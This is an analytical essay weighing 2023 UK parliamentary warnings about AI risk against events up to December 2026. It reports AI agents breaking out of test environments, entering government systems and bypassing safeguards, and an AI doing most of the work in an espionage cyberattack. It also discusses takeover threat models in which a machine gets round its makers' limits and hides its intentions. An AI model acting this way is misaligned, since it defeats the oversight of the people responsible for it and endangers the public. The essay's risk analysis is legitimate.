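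The two-year period in Clifford's warning ended in June 2025. By then, no cyber or biological weapon made with AI had killed large numbers of people. He had said only that AI "could" do this, so his warning was not a firm prediction. The nearest event came a few months later, when a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI in a cyberattack on about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, which shows that it could carry out most of a serious cyber operation, but the purpose of the attack was espionage.

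Clifford had also described a second danger to the science committee in November 2023, that people might put more and more of society under AI's control (House of Commons). His two-year warning did not cover this danger, so the warning's failure is not evidence for or against it.

Millar was right that more capable AI would need a great deal of hardware. Mohamed told MPs that data centres already used 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and that their use might quadruple by 2030. But companies paid for the hardware, and AI still surprised people who followed it closely. A large data centre is a sign that a more powerful model is coming, but not of what the model will be able to do. Mollick told the human rights committee about forecasts made in 2022 of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. The best forecasters gave it a 2.3% chance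 of doing so by 2025, and AI insiders gave it 8%. Two companies' systems did it in 2025.

Millar had also said that a "malevolent global intelligence" could not take over suddenly. No such takeover had happened by December 2026, but there is no sign that a shortage of processors prevented one.

The science committee wrote in August 2023 that AI could not produce "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It was less sure by May 2024, when its final report quoted the financial regulator on "AI's potential for autonomous decision-making". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026 that AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. People gave these agents their tasks but did not choose those steps. The science committee may still be right about sentience, since agents can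 do all this without being sentient.

### Extinction is a separate question

Ngo's success and the failures of Millar and the committee support the view that AI would become capable quickly. These outcomes support some steps of the argument for extinction more than others.

The first step in Cohen's argument was that a capable machine would get round its makers' limits if this helped it to score well. In January 2023 he had to illustrate this with the examples of a dog and a bear. By late 2026 MPs could cite real agents that had left their test environments. These cases undercut Clark's complaint in June 2023 that talk of catastrophe was "in advance of any known pathway", at least for this step.

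There is still no direct evidence for the next step, that a machine could overpower humanity. People discovered the July escape, and within weeks a committee was asking a minister about it. That is mildly reassuring about the AI of 2026, but less so about a more capable system, which might hide its intentions. Whether a machine in control would kill everyone is no clearer than it was in 2023. Rough (2026) told MPs in *AI safety*, a Commons Library briefing that October, that experts still disagreed about what the risks were and how likely they were.

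Humanity's survival to December 2026 is also poor evidence against the warnings, because hardly anyone in the 2023 debates had expected extinction by then. Even the Lords committee that called such fears "exaggerated" was most confident about the three years to February 2027. The scientists Fairfax cited in July 2023 thought AI might be able to disempower humanity within five to twenty years, or between 2028 and 2043. The earliest of those dates was still more than a year and a half away when Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee.
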